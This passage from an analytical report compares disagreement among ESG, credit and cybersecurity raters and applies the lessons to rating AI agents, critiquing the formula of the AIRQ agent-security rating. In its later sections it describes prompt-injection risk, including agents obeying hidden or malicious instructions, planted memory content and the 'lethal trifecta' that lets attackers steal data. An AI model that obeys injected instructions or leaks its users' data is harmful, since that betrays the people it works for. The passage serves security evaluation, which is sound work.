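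This is good evidence against the idea that large companies do more for the world overall. It is weaker evidence about how well they manage their own affairs, because a coal company can run an excellent safety programme and still get a poor SDG score for selling coal. Robeco's scoring rule may also work against large companies. A company with a negative score on any of the 17 goals gets its lowest score as its total, and a company with many lines of business has more chances to get a negative score. All three researchers have ties to Robeco, which makes one of the scores.

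Differences in reporting probably explain a good part of the size effect at Refinitiv, where companies lose points for data they don't report, but these studies don't show exactly how much. A cleaner test would compare ratings with something outsiders measure the same way at companies of all sizes. This would be fairly easy for AI agents. A researcher could run the same attacks on products from large and small developers, then check whether ratings based on documents favour the large developers more than the test results do.

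### How the treatment of missing data changes a ranking

A rater can fill a gap in a company's disclosures with the worst possible score, the industry average or an estimate based on other information, such as the company's revenue and the fuel it burns. The choice may depend on whether other companies report the missing information. *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) reports that some ESG analysts said they assume a company performs badly if it alone is silent on an important issue for its industry. If hardly any company in the industry reports on the issue, they are likely to treat it as unimportant and give every company the average.

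An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. Four companies in one industry get scores from 0 to 10 for safety and emissions, and each company's overall score is the average of the two. Company B has the best safety record but hasn't published its emissions.

| Company | Safety | Emissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| B | 8 | not published | ? |
| C | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
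| D | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

The average emissions score of the other three is 6. Suppose also that a rater who knows B's fuel type would estimate B's score at 3.

| Rule for the missing score | Score entered | B's total | B's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible score | 0 | 4.0 | 4th |
| Industry average | 6 | 7.0 | 1st |
| Estimate | 3 | 5.5 | 3rd |

B can rank first, third or last, even though all three raters have the same information about it. An investor who saw only the totals might think the raters had different opinions of the company.

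The rules also give companies different incentives to publish. Suppose B's emissions deserve a 2, so that full disclosure would give it a total of 5. By publishing, B would lose two points under the industry-average rule but gain one under the worst-score rule. The industry-average rule therefore protects a poor performer that doesn't publish, while the worst-score rule penalises a small company that can't afford to measure its emissions.

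An estimate can avoid both problems, but only if the rater has good information to base it on. The rater should also mark which scores are estimates, or buyers will mistake them for measurements. Leaving out the missing score and averaging the rest doesn't avoid the problem, because it would give B an 8, which amounts to assuming that its emissions are as good as its safety record.

### When more disclosure brings more disagreement

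Raters can agree about a company that publishes little if they all fill in the missing information the same way. Christensen and colleagues expected raters to disagree more as companies published more, because raters would then have to choose which facts to use and decide what counts as good. If a company publishes only its rate of injuries that lead to time off work, all raters will probably use that figure. If it also publishes deaths, lost workdays and compensation claims, raters can choose different figures or weight them differently.

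In 2015, for example, the software company Workday adopted new guidelines from the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which sets standards for sustainability reports, and the company's report grew from 54 pages to 98. Thomson Reuters then raised Workday's environmental rating, MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged. All three raters raised its social rating.

To test the idea more widely, Christensen and colleagues collected ratings from these three agencies for 5,637 companies in 69 countries between 2004 and 2016. They put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of a company's ratings in a given year. The average disagreement was 12.3 points. They measured disclosure with a Bloomberg score, also out of 100, that reflects how many of Bloomberg's data points a company has published. These figures come from the 2019 version of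 their paper.

Some companies might be hard to rate for reasons unrelated to disclosure. Christensen and colleagues therefore used firm fixed effects, which compare each company with itself in other years. When a company's disclosure score rose by one standard deviation, or about 15 points, disagreement rose by 1.41 points, about 11% of the average.

They also studied what happened when countries or stock exchanges made ESG disclosure mandatory. They used a difference-in-differences test, which compares the change at affected companies with the change over the same period at companies that faced no new rule. The rules raised disclosure scores by 1.4 points and disagreement by 0.43. Disagreement showed no sign of rising in the year before a rule took effect, which makes it more plausible that the rules caused the increase.

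That second result is fairly weak. Many of the affected companies came from a few countries, and Christensen and colleagues urge caution about it. The effect is also about three times as large as the fixed-effects result implies for such a small rise in disclosure. The two results are compatible given the wide margin of error, but the test adds little information about the size of the effect.

The measure of disagreement may also have inflated the results. Thomson Reuters spread its ratings widely, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points, while Sustainalytics kept most of its ratings close together, with a standard deviation of 9.8. Suppose all three agencies think a company is average. Their ratings would be 54, 57 and 48, and the disagreement would be about 4.5 points. If all three think it is one standard deviation above average, their ratings would be about 79, 67 and 61. The disagreement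 would double to about 9 points, even though the agencies still agreed on how the company compared with the average.

Christensen and colleagues found more disagreement about companies with very high or very low average ratings, as this would predict. When they accounted for this pattern by sorting companies into three groups by average rating, the disclosure effect fell by more than a third, to about 0.9 points, but remained statistically significant. Disclosure probably increased disagreement in their data, but by less than their main estimate.

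The effect came mainly from environmental and social disclosure. Governance disclosure made little difference, perhaps because investors and regulators have spent decades settling what good governance looks like. In the 2022 version, published in *The Accounting Review*, Christensen and colleagues add that raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies, and that disclosure seems to increase disagreement about outcomes more than about policies.

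In an article for investors, Christensen and colleagues point out that raters can easily agree on whether a company has a diversity policy. The percentage of women it employs is just as factual, but raters have to decide whether 30% is good, and the answer may depend on the industry and country. Christensen and colleagues worry that raters could therefore concentrate on policies, which are easier to agree on but may have no real effect. Raters of AI agents could make the same mistake. They would probably agree on whether an agent has an approval step, but a buyer also needs to know how often the agent obeys a hidden instruction.

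More disagreement doesn't always mean worse ratings. Suppose a company deserves a 5 for safety but publishes nothing, and two raters both give it a zero. They agree, but both are wrong by five points. The company then publishes its injury rate, and one rater gives it a 7 and the other a 3. They now disagree by four points, but each is wrong by only two, and the average of their scores is correct. Christensen and colleagues measured disagreement, not accuracy, so their results don't show whether disclosure made ratings better or worse.

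### Evidence that reports reduce disagreement

Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for raters in the US. In *Does Voluntary ESG Reporting Resolve Disagreement among ESG Rating Agencies?*, they showed that raters disagreed less about companies that chose to issue ESG reports than about companies that didn't. They also reported, in a CLS Blue Sky Blog article called *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (2022), that raters disagreed less when reports were longer, but more when reports were more positive. The link between reporting and agreement was stronger when an outside firm, especially an accounting firm, had checked the report. Raters also agreed more about companies that made advanced use of the GRI standards.

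Reports may help investors too. Kimbrough, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Voluntary ESG Disclosure and Heterogeneous Beliefs among ESG Investors*, studied actively managed US funds that describe themselves as ESG funds, using data on 1,688 companies from 2006 to 2022. They compared the percentage of each fund invested in a company with the company's percentage of a market index. A manager who puts 3% of a fund into a company that makes up 2% of the index presumably thinks well of it. They measured disagreement about a company as the standard deviation of this difference across all the funds that could hold its shares.

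ESG funds disagreed less about companies that had published an ESG report in the past year, and less still when the report was longer. The effect was stronger for reports that were easier to read, had more pictures, or were more credible, meaning they had more links to outside sources or a more negative or neutral tone. Assurance from an accounting firm also seemed to help, but the evidence for that was weaker. The effect was smaller among funds without an ESG label.

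Companies that choose to publish may differ from those that don't, so the team also used a 2018 letter in which the head of the asset manager BlackRock pressed companies to pay more attention to society. Disagreement fell at companies that BlackRock's ESG funds held and that began reporting in 2018 or 2019, compared with companies that those funds didn't hold and that never reported. This only partly solves the problem, because BlackRock sent the letter to all the companies it held, but the test counts only those that chose to respond with a report.

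The result for investors is compatible with Christensen and colleagues' result for raters. A rater has to turn each fact into a score, so every new fact is another chance to disagree. A fund manager only has to decide how many shares to hold. Two managers could interpret the same injury figures differently and still end up with similar holdings, because the report has removed other doubts about the company.

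But this can't explain why the two teams got opposite results for raters. In the 2025 paper, Kimbrough and colleagues again found that raters disagreed less about companies with ESG reports. About 98% of the reports' effect on investors was direct rather than through greater agreement among raters, which suggests that the fund managers were reading the reports themselves.

The two teams' methods differ in several ways that could matter.

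| | Christensen and colleagues | Kimbrough and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69 countries, about a third of the data from the US | US only |
| Raters | MSCI, Thomson Reuters, Sustainalytics | KLD, S&P Global, Vigeo Eiris |
| Disclosure | Share of Bloomberg's data points published | Whether the company issued an ESG report |
| Disagreement | Spread of scores out of 100 | Spread of percentile ranks |

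Kimbrough and colleagues' measure is better because it uses percentile ranks, which aren't affected when one agency spreads its scores more widely than another. The difference in disclosure measures may matter just as much. A report can explain figures and put them in context, while Bloomberg's score only reflects how many figures a company publishes. Applying both methods to the same companies and raters would show which difference matters more.

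The form of disclosure seems to matter. Cheng, Lou and Yang, in *ESG Reporting Divergence*, measured how much US companies' ESG reports differed. Reports were more alike when companies used the same reporting framework, and raters disagreed less when reports were more alike. *ESG Rating Disagreement and ESG Disclosure*, a review of 51 studies by the team that wrote the 2024 paper, concludes that disclosure can reduce disagreement, depending on the disclosure itself and the institutions around it. Christensen and colleagues expect the effect they found to weaken or reverse as analysts come to agree on which measures to use and how to read them.

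Agent developers could have the same problem if they publish more without a common format. One might report that its agent resisted 95% of attacks and another 80%, but the second may have used much harder attacks. Raters would have more facts about both agents and could still reasonably disagree about which was safer.

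## Credit ratings and company cybersecurity ratings

Credit raters agree almost perfectly, and their ratings can be tested because a borrower eventually repays or defaults. No later event can prove an ESG rater wrong. Cybersecurity raters score companies on how exposed they are to attack, so their ratings can be tested against later breaches. If a measurable outcome were enough to make raters agree, cybersecurity ratings should agree nearly as well as credit ratings.

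### Why credit raters agree

Berg and colleagues give two reasons for the close agreement among credit raters. Credit ratings have a clear target, which is default, and companies report their finances under accounting standards that have converged over the past century, so two agencies rating the same borrower start from much the same numbers. Comparing credit ratings with ESG ratings can't show which reason matters more, because ESG raters have neither a shared target nor standard data.

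The 99% correlation that Berg and colleagues cite is a rough figure. They calculated it as an illustration from data in a 1998 paper by Jewell and Livingston, replacing the letter grades with whole numbers. Researchers don't usually report correlations for credit ratings because the steps between grades such as AAA, AA+ and AA may not be equal.

Agencies whose grades correlate that highly can still often disagree by small amounts. Suppose each agency's grades have a standard deviation of four steps, and two agencies differ by one step on half of all borrowers, equally often in each direction. Their grades would still have a correlation of about 0.98. One step can matter a lot to a borrower near the investment-grade cutoff, because many funds aren't allowed to buy bonds rated below it.

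To check credit ratings, agencies and researchers group borrowers by their grade on a certain date and count how many default over the following years. Suppose three grades each contain 1,000 borrowers, and after five years 2 in the top grade, 20 in the middle grade and 150 in the bottom grade have defaulted. The agency has put the grades in the right order, but if investors took the middle grade to mean a risk of one in 200, the true risk was four times as high. Ratings can therefore rank borrowers correctly and still mislead investors about how risky they are.

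### When the agencies were wrong together

Mortgage securities before 2008 are the best-known case of credit raters agreeing and being wrong. Banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold the right to the payments in slices. Investors in the safest slice got their money first, so they would lose money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted. The agencies rated these slices AAA, and many got that rating from more than one agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 lost that rating after house prices fell across the United States.

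An invented example shows how a single shared assumption can cause an error this large. A bundle contains 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the safest slice loses money only if more than 25 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is less than one in 100,000. Now suppose house prices have a one-in-20 chance of collapsing, and each loan's chance of default is 40% if they collapse and just over 8% otherwise. Each loan still has a 10% chance of default overall, but the safest slice now has about a one-in-20 chance of losing money. Two agencies that both assumed independence would agree on the risk but understate it by a factor of more than a thousand.

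The credit rating agencies allowed for some connection between defaults, but not nearly enough. Using similar data and methods helped them agree, but also led them to make the same mistake. Raters of AI agents could repeat it. Most agents are built on a few underlying models, so one flaw in a model could expose many agents at once, and a rater who scores each agent separately could miss that risk.

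### Who pays for the rating

Borrowers usually pay for their own credit ratings. A borrower can therefore ask several agencies what grade they would give and hire the most generous one, a practice called rating shopping.

Borrowers who shop among agencies can inflate their published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent errors that average zero and follow a bell curve. If the borrower always publishes the best of the three grades, then on average the published grade will be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of those errors. Investors won't notice, because they never see the other two grades. An agency that wants to win business also has a reason to be generous.

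Berg and colleagues mention rating shopping as a possible cause of divergence between credit ratings. They cite Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund (2017), who suggested that credit raters may have incentives to inflate certain ratings. Berg and colleagues say shopping doesn't apply to ESG ratings, because investors pay for them. An agent developer that paid for its own rating could shop around as a borrower can, unless it had to disclose every rating it had commissioned.

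### How outside scans become a score

Bitsight, SecurityScorecard and RiskRecon rate companies mainly from what they can observe over the internet, without needing a company's help. According to SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, a 2023 report produced with the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, the rater maps the internet addresses and domains that a company owns or uses, looks for problems there, such as outdated browsers or known software flaws, and turns the findings into scores. The Bitsight data used in *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) included 3.2 billion measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations from a single year.

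The raters organise and score their findings differently. Bitsight's *Cybersecurity Ratings* lists 25 "risk vectors" in four categories: signs of compromised systems, security practices, risky user behaviour and publicly disclosed breaches. Bitsight's scale runs from 250 to 900. *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* (Keskin et al., 2021) reports that RiskRecon uses 39 criteria and a scale that goes up to 10, and considers how severe a problem is and how valuable the affected system is.

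SecurityScorecard has published more of its method. Sohval (2024), in *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores*, explains how the company combines more than 200 types of measurement. It compares each result with the average for organisations that have a similar number of systems on the internet:

z = (number of findings − average for that size) / standard deviation for that size

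Suppose a company has 30 exposed remote-desktop services, and companies of its size have an average of 20 with a standard deviation of 5. Its z-score is 2, meaning it is two standard deviations worse than average. SecurityScorecard multiplies each z-score by a weight based on how strongly that measurement has correlated with past breaches, then adds up the results and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. SecurityScorecard accounts for size more carefully than Refinitiv did in its ESG scores, because it compares large companies only with other large companies.

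*Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) points out that scans don't capture many aspects of a company's internal security. A rater usually can't see from outside whether a company tests its backups or how quickly it removes a former employee's access. Antonio Ramos, writing for ISACA, a professional association, calls the resulting ratings biased because raters can check only what is visible without the vendor's authorisation. Ramos runs another rating agency, which promotes a different approach, but scans do have this limitation.

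Raters can also have an incomplete list of a company's systems. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) note in *Scoring the Unscorables* that raters may not know which internet addresses belong to a company, and that scan data is lacking for many small and medium-sized companies. They instead estimated the chance of a breach from the technologies they could detect on a company's website.

Even with a complete map, raters can't apply every check to every company. For instance, they can't inspect the settings of an email protection that a company doesn't use. Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, studied 5,188 sets of results from a commercial rating platform and found that low-scoring results tended to involve fewer applicable checks. Agent raters will have the same problem. If an agent can't send email, a rater shouldn't treat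 its lack of a defence against leaking data by email as a weakness.

### Four scores for one university

Few studies compare several cybersecurity ratings. Keskin and colleagues invited ten rating companies to assess their university, the University at Albany in New York. Only four supplied a report for free, and the other six, which did not include Bitsight or RiskRecon, wanted a fee first.

| Rater | Score | Share of maximum | Rater's interpretation |
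|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 482 out of 850 | 57% | High risk |
| Bitsight | 540–570 out of 900 | 60–63% | Bottom 30% of the education sector |
| RiskRecon | 6.8 out of 10 | 68% | Bottom 20% of the education sector |
| ComplyScore | 80 out of 100 | 80% | B |

Keskin and colleagues compared the scores using percentages, which are somewhat misleading. Bitsight's scale starts at 250, so a score of 540 to 570 is only 45% to 49% of the way up. The interpretations of the scores are more informative, and on those, three of the four raters broadly agreed that the university was doing badly. The exception was ComplyScore, whose score was only a preliminary part of a fuller, compliance-focused assessment based on questionnaires and documents.

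The raters agreed less on details. Bitsight reported problems with botnet infections, which let criminals control computers remotely, and with spam from the university's network. RiskRecon gave the university 10 out of 10 in a category that covers signs of current compromise, and ComplyScore's report implied no infections in the past year. Whether a computer is infected is a question of fact, so the disagreement looks like measurement divergence, although the raters may have examined different addresses or periods.

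The study covered only one university, which is far too small a sample for a correlation. Hanad and colleagues nevertheless describe it as finding substantial disagreement about "the same organizations". The study shows that cybersecurity ratings can differ noticeably, but it doesn't show how often they do.

Scores for individual software flaws are another test of whether raters agree when there is an observable event to predict. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared prominent scoring systems and found a "profound lack of agreement". CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, EPSS predicts whether attackers will exploit it, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Of these three, only EPSS tries to predict an observable event, and such an event can't make raters agree if some of them are answering a different question.

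### Do the scores predict breaches?

The main cybersecurity raters test their scores against breaches or insurance claims. Bitsight compared its ratings with publicly disclosed breaches over two years. Sohval, a vice president at SecurityScorecard, did the same with that company's scores, using breaches from 2019 to mid-2023. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022) compared Bitsight ratings with claims and incident notifications from the broker's insurance clients.

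| Test | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bitsight's own test | 27,458 companies, 2,671 breaches | Companies rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to have a breach as those rated 700 or higher |
| Marsh McLennan's test of Bitsight | About 12,000 organisations | Companies rated 300–500 were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as those rated 750 or higher |
| Sohval's test of SecurityScorecard | 16,583 breached organisations and 16,583 others | Organisations graded F were 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as those graded A |

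The tests use different outcomes and cut-offs, so the larger figure for SecurityScorecard doesn't mean that its scores are better. Sohval also describes using the breach data to choose the weights, but doesn't mention testing the result on a separate set of breaches. Some of the fit could therefore be due to chance patterns in the data. With more than 33,000 organisations the exaggeration may be small, but measuring it would require a test on new breaches.

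Marsh McLennan's test is more convincing because it took the ratings from the start of each year and then counted incidents during that year. Even so, a poor rating is a weak warning about any one company. The average incident rate was 2.35% a year, and the best-rated group must have been below that, since every other group had a higher rate. The worst-rated group's rate was 4.8 times the best group's, so it was at most about 11%. Roughly nine out of ten companies in the worst group therefore had no recorded incident in a given year. The ratings are useful to an insurer with thousands of clients, but much less useful to a buyer choosing between two suppliers.

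The overall Bitsight rating was the fifth-best predictor in the study, behind four of its own components, including how quickly a company fixes known flaws and whether its desktop software is up to date. Marsh McLennan explains that these components had too little weight in the overall rating, and says Bitsight planned to use the study to revise it.

A measurable outcome probably improves ratings mainly by showing raters which signals matter, so they can change their weights. But raters using different data may reach different conclusions. Sohval found that weaknesses in encrypted connections (TLS) had the strongest correlation with public breaches, while in Marsh McLennan's data the same kind of weakness was among the less informative signals. Outdated software was a warning sign in both tests. If each rater tunes its weights to its own record of breaches, the ratings could improve without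 becoming much more similar.

Company size complicates all these tests. In SecurityScorecard's joint study with Marsh McLennan, which covered about 12,000 insured organisations, 1.6% of those with revenue below $100 million had an incident, compared with 9.9% of those above $1 billion, a sixfold difference before accounting for security. Large companies have more systems to attack and may also be more likely to notice and report an incident. Sohval dealt with this by matching breached and unbreached organisations on their number of internet-facing systems.

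Pocock and Poynter's *How broadening our use of cybersecurity data can help insurers* describes a 2024 study in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re compared Bitsight data with insurance claims. Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* reports that the number of internet addresses a company had was a strong predictor of claims. That number was surprisingly weakly related to revenue, so adjusting for revenue alone would not remove its effect.

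None of these tests is fully independent. Bitsight and SecurityScorecard each tested their own product. Marsh McLennan kept its claims data private when it tested Bitsight, which is a useful safeguard, but Bitsight supplied the ratings and distributes the report. Gallagher Re had a partnership with Bitsight, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Gallagher Re picks BitSight to unlock cyber-modelling insights*. The financial data company IHS Markit, now part of S&P Global, also found that Bitsight ratings predicted breaches, and it built investment signals from them. It isn't clear who paid for the outside firms' tests, but those firms had commercial reasons to want the data to be useful.

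The raters' marketing makes it harder for buyers to judge the ratings. Bitsight's *Should Security Ratings Require Independent Verification?* claims that Bitsight is the only rating service with independent verification that its ratings correlate with breaches. SecurityScorecard's *Competitive Comparison* claims independent validation for its own scores and says that Bitsight's algorithm has no public validation. In a fair test, someone with no stake in either rater would compare both sets of ratings for the same companies with those companies' later incidents.

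### Fairness rules and fading influence

Companies complained about these ratings early on. In 2017, JPMorgan's chief information security officer, Rohan Amin, told reporters that the raters' methods were proprietary and lacked transparency, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Firms Issue Principles for Cyber Risk Ratings Used by Insurers* (2017). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce responded to such concerns with its *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* (2017), which about 40 organisations supported, including JPMorgan, Bitsight, SecurityScorecard and RiskRecon.

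The principles give rated companies the right to see their rating and the data that changes it, to challenge the rating and to submit corrections. Raters should validate their methods, publish how well their models have performed, and give notice before changing them. A company's rating should not depend directly on whether it is a customer. These rules would be sensible for agent ratings too.

But the principles would do little to make ratings agree, because they contain no common definition of security, list of checks or test for comparing raters. Under the principles, raters should also not publicise an individual organisation's rating. This avoids alerting attackers to companies with weak security, but it also makes it difficult for outside researchers to collect several ratings of the same companies, as Berg and colleagues did for ESG.

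Transparency also conflicts with the raters' wish to protect their formulas. Hanad and colleagues point out that a platform that tells customers exactly how each fix would change their score gradually reveals how it calculates scores. Their solution is a separate model that gives approximate answers and flags the less reliable ones. This protects the rater's formula but doesn't help outsiders check whether it is sound.

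Forrester's *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026), by an analyst who reviews these products, predicts that ratings will lose influence. Customers already use them far more to monitor suppliers than to monitor their own systems. They increasingly want to know which problems to fix first, and they can't work that out from outside scans alone. Forrester expects raters to compete on threat intelligence, meaning information about what attackers are doing. Buyers of agent ratings may likewise find a list of specific weaknesses more useful than a grade.

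### Which comparison fits AI agents

Agent ratings will probably resemble company cybersecurity ratings much more than credit ratings. Raters can try to forecast breaches of agents, but they have no equivalent of the standard financial accounts and long record of defaults that credit ratings draw on.

The small number of agents is one obstacle. Suppose a rater correctly divides 100 agents into a safe group of 50, each with a 3% chance of a serious incident in a year, and a risky group of 50, each with a 9% chance. The safe group would average 1.5 incidents a year and the risky group 4.5. But there is about a one-in-seven chance that the safe group would have at least as many incidents as the risky group, which would make a good rating look useless. Marsh McLennan had almost 16,000 annual records, and SecurityScorecard still called such data relatively sparse.

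Many incidents will also go unreported. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* warns that inconsistent reporting distorts even company breach data. When an agent sends a file to an attacker, the record may look like ordinary work, so the agent's owner may never find out.

The number of incidents also depends on how often attackers try. Suppose a popular agent obeys one in 1,000 malicious instructions and encounters 10,000, while an obscure agent obeys one in 100 and encounters 100. The popular agent will have about ten incidents and the obscure one about one, although the popular agent is ten times as resistant. A rater that tuned its weights to incident counts without knowing the number of attempts would penalise popular agents. This is less of a problem for credit raters, since every borrower has payments to make.

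Agents also change quickly. Companies often discover a breach months after it happens, so Sohval had to estimate the date of each breach and averaged the company's measurements over the eight weeks around it. An error of a few weeks matters little if a company's security changes slowly, but a developer can replace an agent's model or add a new tool in that time. An incident in December may then be evidence about a different product from the one a rater examined in September, even if both have the same name.

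A rater with access to an AI agent can attack a test copy thousands of times and count how often it fails, which gives it a measurable outcome without waiting for a real breach. This is an advantage over credit raters, which can't make a company default to check its grade, and cybersecurity raters, which can't break into a company without permission. However, two agent raters that used the same attacks would both miss any weakness those attacks don't expose.

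## The AI Risk Quadrant, a rating of 100 agents from public evidence

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), which Neelou and colleagues published in June 2026, rates 100 agents using their developers' documentation, public vulnerability records and other people's research. It does not involve attacking the agents, and Neelou and colleagues say it is neither a penetration test nor a certification. Because it relies on existing evidence, its method is closer to an ESG rater's than to that of a company that scans systems over the internet.

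Adversa AI, the Tel Aviv company that leads the project, sells agent security. It attacks customers' agents to find weaknesses and controls what those agents do in use. Its press release, *AIRQ* (2026), nevertheless calls the rating independent. Adversa AI's *Authors & Contributors* lists people from NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, but also from Cisco and CrowdStrike, which sell security products. Adversa AI also released SecureClaw, an open-source security tool for the agent OpenClaw, a few months before it published a rating of OpenClaw.

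There is no evidence that these interests changed any score. But a company that sells protection for agents benefits if buyers believe that most agents lack it. One safeguard is that Adversa publishes its formulas and the scores behind each result, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Developers can also submit corrections with supporting evidence.

### Three scores for each agent

The first score, attack surface (A), runs from 1 to 10 and describes how easily an attacker could compromise the agent. Adversa AI scores ten factors from 0 to 4 and weights them as follows.

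| Factor | What the rater considers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | Running code and commands, calling other software | 15% |
| External data | Web pages, emails, files and other outside content | 14% |
| User input | Malicious instructions given directly to the agent | 12% |
| Memory | Planted content that persists between sessions | 10% |
| Orchestration | Long chains of actions without supervision | 10% |
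| Reasoning | Manipulation of the agent's goals | 8% |
| Planning | Manipulation of how the agent breaks up a task | 8% |
| Inter-agent | Trust in messages from other agents | 8% |
| Configuration | Settings files, plug-ins and their suppliers | 8% |
| Output | Links and images that could leak data | 7% |

Published evidence of an attack can raise a factor to as much as 5. A is then twice the weighted average. Any agent that reads outside content, has access to private data and can send data out also gets a minimum of 4.8. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025, because an attacker can use it to steal data through prompt injection.

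Blast radius (B) also runs from 1 to 10, and a higher score means an attacker could do more damage. It has six factors. Code execution and network access count for 20% each. Access to files, access to credentials, freedom to act without approval and the ability to change live systems count for 15% each.

The score for defence controls (D) runs from 0 to 15, and here higher is better. Adversa gives 0 to 3 points for each of five defences: input filtering, isolation from other systems, control over the agent's actions, output filtering, and monitoring. An agent gets 0 for isolation if it runs with all of its user's privileges, and needs a sandbox enforced by the operating system, with limited access to files and the network, to get 3.

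The five defences count equally, so good logs of what an agent did can make up for the lack of a sandbox that would have stopped it. Neelou and colleagues found that 37% of the agents did well on logging and poorly on the other four defences.

### The composite score

Adversa combines the three scores into one number, where higher is better:

score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

The same formula can be written in a way that is easier to interpret:

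score = B × [1 + A/(A + 5) × (D/7 − 1)]

The score starts from B, the blast radius. If D is exactly 7, the part in square brackets equals 1 and the score is B, whatever the attack surface. The score is lower than B if D is below 7 and higher if D is above 7, and a larger attack surface increases the difference in both cases.

Adversa treats 7 points as adequate defence, although that is slightly less than half of those available. The 5 in the formula comes from the 4.8 minimum for agents with the lethal trifecta.

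Adversa AI suggests reading a score of 6 or more as minimal risk, 5 to 6 as low, 4 to 5 as medium, 3 to 4 as high and below 3 as critical. The labels on its agent profiles don't match these bands. For example, *ServiceNow AI Agents Security Risks* gives ServiceNow's agents the label "High" with a score of 5.95, which is in the low-risk band. A buyer who reads only the label could reject an agent that scored as low risk.

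### Why a more dangerous agent can score higher

Suppose two agents have the same attack surface, A = 6, and the same defences, D = 7, but an attacker who takes over the first can do twice as much damage, B. The table compares their AIRQ scores with those of an imaginary second rater, who calculates risk as A × B × (1 − D/15), where lower is better.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
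| Blast radius | 8 | 4 |
| AIRQ score (higher is better) | 8, minimal risk | 4, medium risk |
| Second rater's risk score (lower is better) | 25.6 | 12.8 |

AIRQ ranks the first agent above the second, and the second rater ranks them in the opposite order, even though both raters have the same facts about the agents and agree on every underlying score.

Adversa designed the score to work this way. The company says the score expresses "AI Risk Appetite", meaning how much capability an organisation can adopt when an agent's defences match its exposure. On this view, a well-defended agent with limited capabilities is safe but not very useful, so it shouldn't get a high score. That is reasonable to measure, but the press release presents AIRQ as a tool for security teams deciding "which AI agents are safe to deploy", and a buyer with that question could easily misread the score.

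Blast radius is also a poor measure of usefulness. For network access, an agent that can reach any address gets 3 points if it has protection against server-side request forgery, an attack that tricks a system into contacting internal addresses that outsiders can't reach, and 4 points if it doesn't. Removing the protection would raise B by half a point. If the other scores stayed the same, an agent with D = 7 could go from B = 5.5 to B = 6 and move from low to minimal risk without becoming any more useful to its owner.

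The same thing happens with real products from Parloa and Replicant, which both make voice agents for customer service centres. Adversa AI's *Parloa Agent Security Risks* gives Parloa an attack surface of 4.8, a blast radius of 2.13 and defences of 8. Adversa AI's *Replicant Agent Security Risks* lists the same attack surface, a larger blast radius of 2.5 and weaker defences of 7. Parloa is at least as safe on all three measures, yet its overall score is lower, at 2.28 compared with 2.50 for Replicant.

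Adversa AI advises buyers to compare agents only within the same class and quadrant, and these two agents share both. Differences between classes can be larger. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks* gives OpenClaw, which runs on its owner's computer and can use nearly everything on it, a blast radius of 9.25 and only one point out of 15 for defence. OpenClaw still scores 4.24. Adversa AI's *Claude Agent Security Risks* gives Anthropic's assistant Claude a score of 3.00, with a blast radius of 3 and seven points for defence.

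Applying the second rater's formula to Adversa's own figures for 20 of the agents, including Claude, OpenClaw, Cursor and Salesforce's Agentforce, shows how much the formula matters. When both rankings run from best to worst, the rank correlation between the resulting ranking and AIRQ's is about −0.74, so agents that rank high on one tend to rank low on the other. AIRQ's ranking is much closer to a simple ranking by blast radius with the most damaging agents at the top (0.89).

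These 20 agents are not a random sample, and they come from several classes. Adversa AI's *Agent Rankings* warns that comparisons across classes can be "category errors", although it also ranks all the agents together. Even so, the calculation shows that two agent raters could disagree strongly without measuring anything differently. Weights caused only about 6% of the divergence among ESG ratings. But Berg and colleagues could assume that a better result on an indicator never lowers an ESG rating. That assumption is false for AIRQ, where a smaller blast radius lowers the score.

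### More credit for defences that outsiders can check

Adversa limits the points for each defence according to the evidence for it. A defence can earn up to 3 points if outsiders can verify it, for instance because researchers have tested it or the code is open. It can earn up to 2 if the developer has published technical documentation, and up to 1 if the rater can only infer it from the agent's design. A defence with no evidence earns nothing.

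The effect on the score can be large. For example, four hypothetical agents might each have A = 6, B = 6 and five equally strong defences, and differ only in what the public knows about them.

| Evidence for the five defences | Points for each | D | AIRQ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can verify them | 3 | 15 | 9.7 |
| Developer has documented them | 2 | 10 | 7.4 |
| Rater can only infer them | 1 | 5 | 5.1 |
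| None | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |

The best-documented agent scores more than three times as high as the one with no evidence, although all four are equally hard to exploit. This disclosure bias is similar to Refinitiv's practice of giving companies the worst possible value for data they didn't report.

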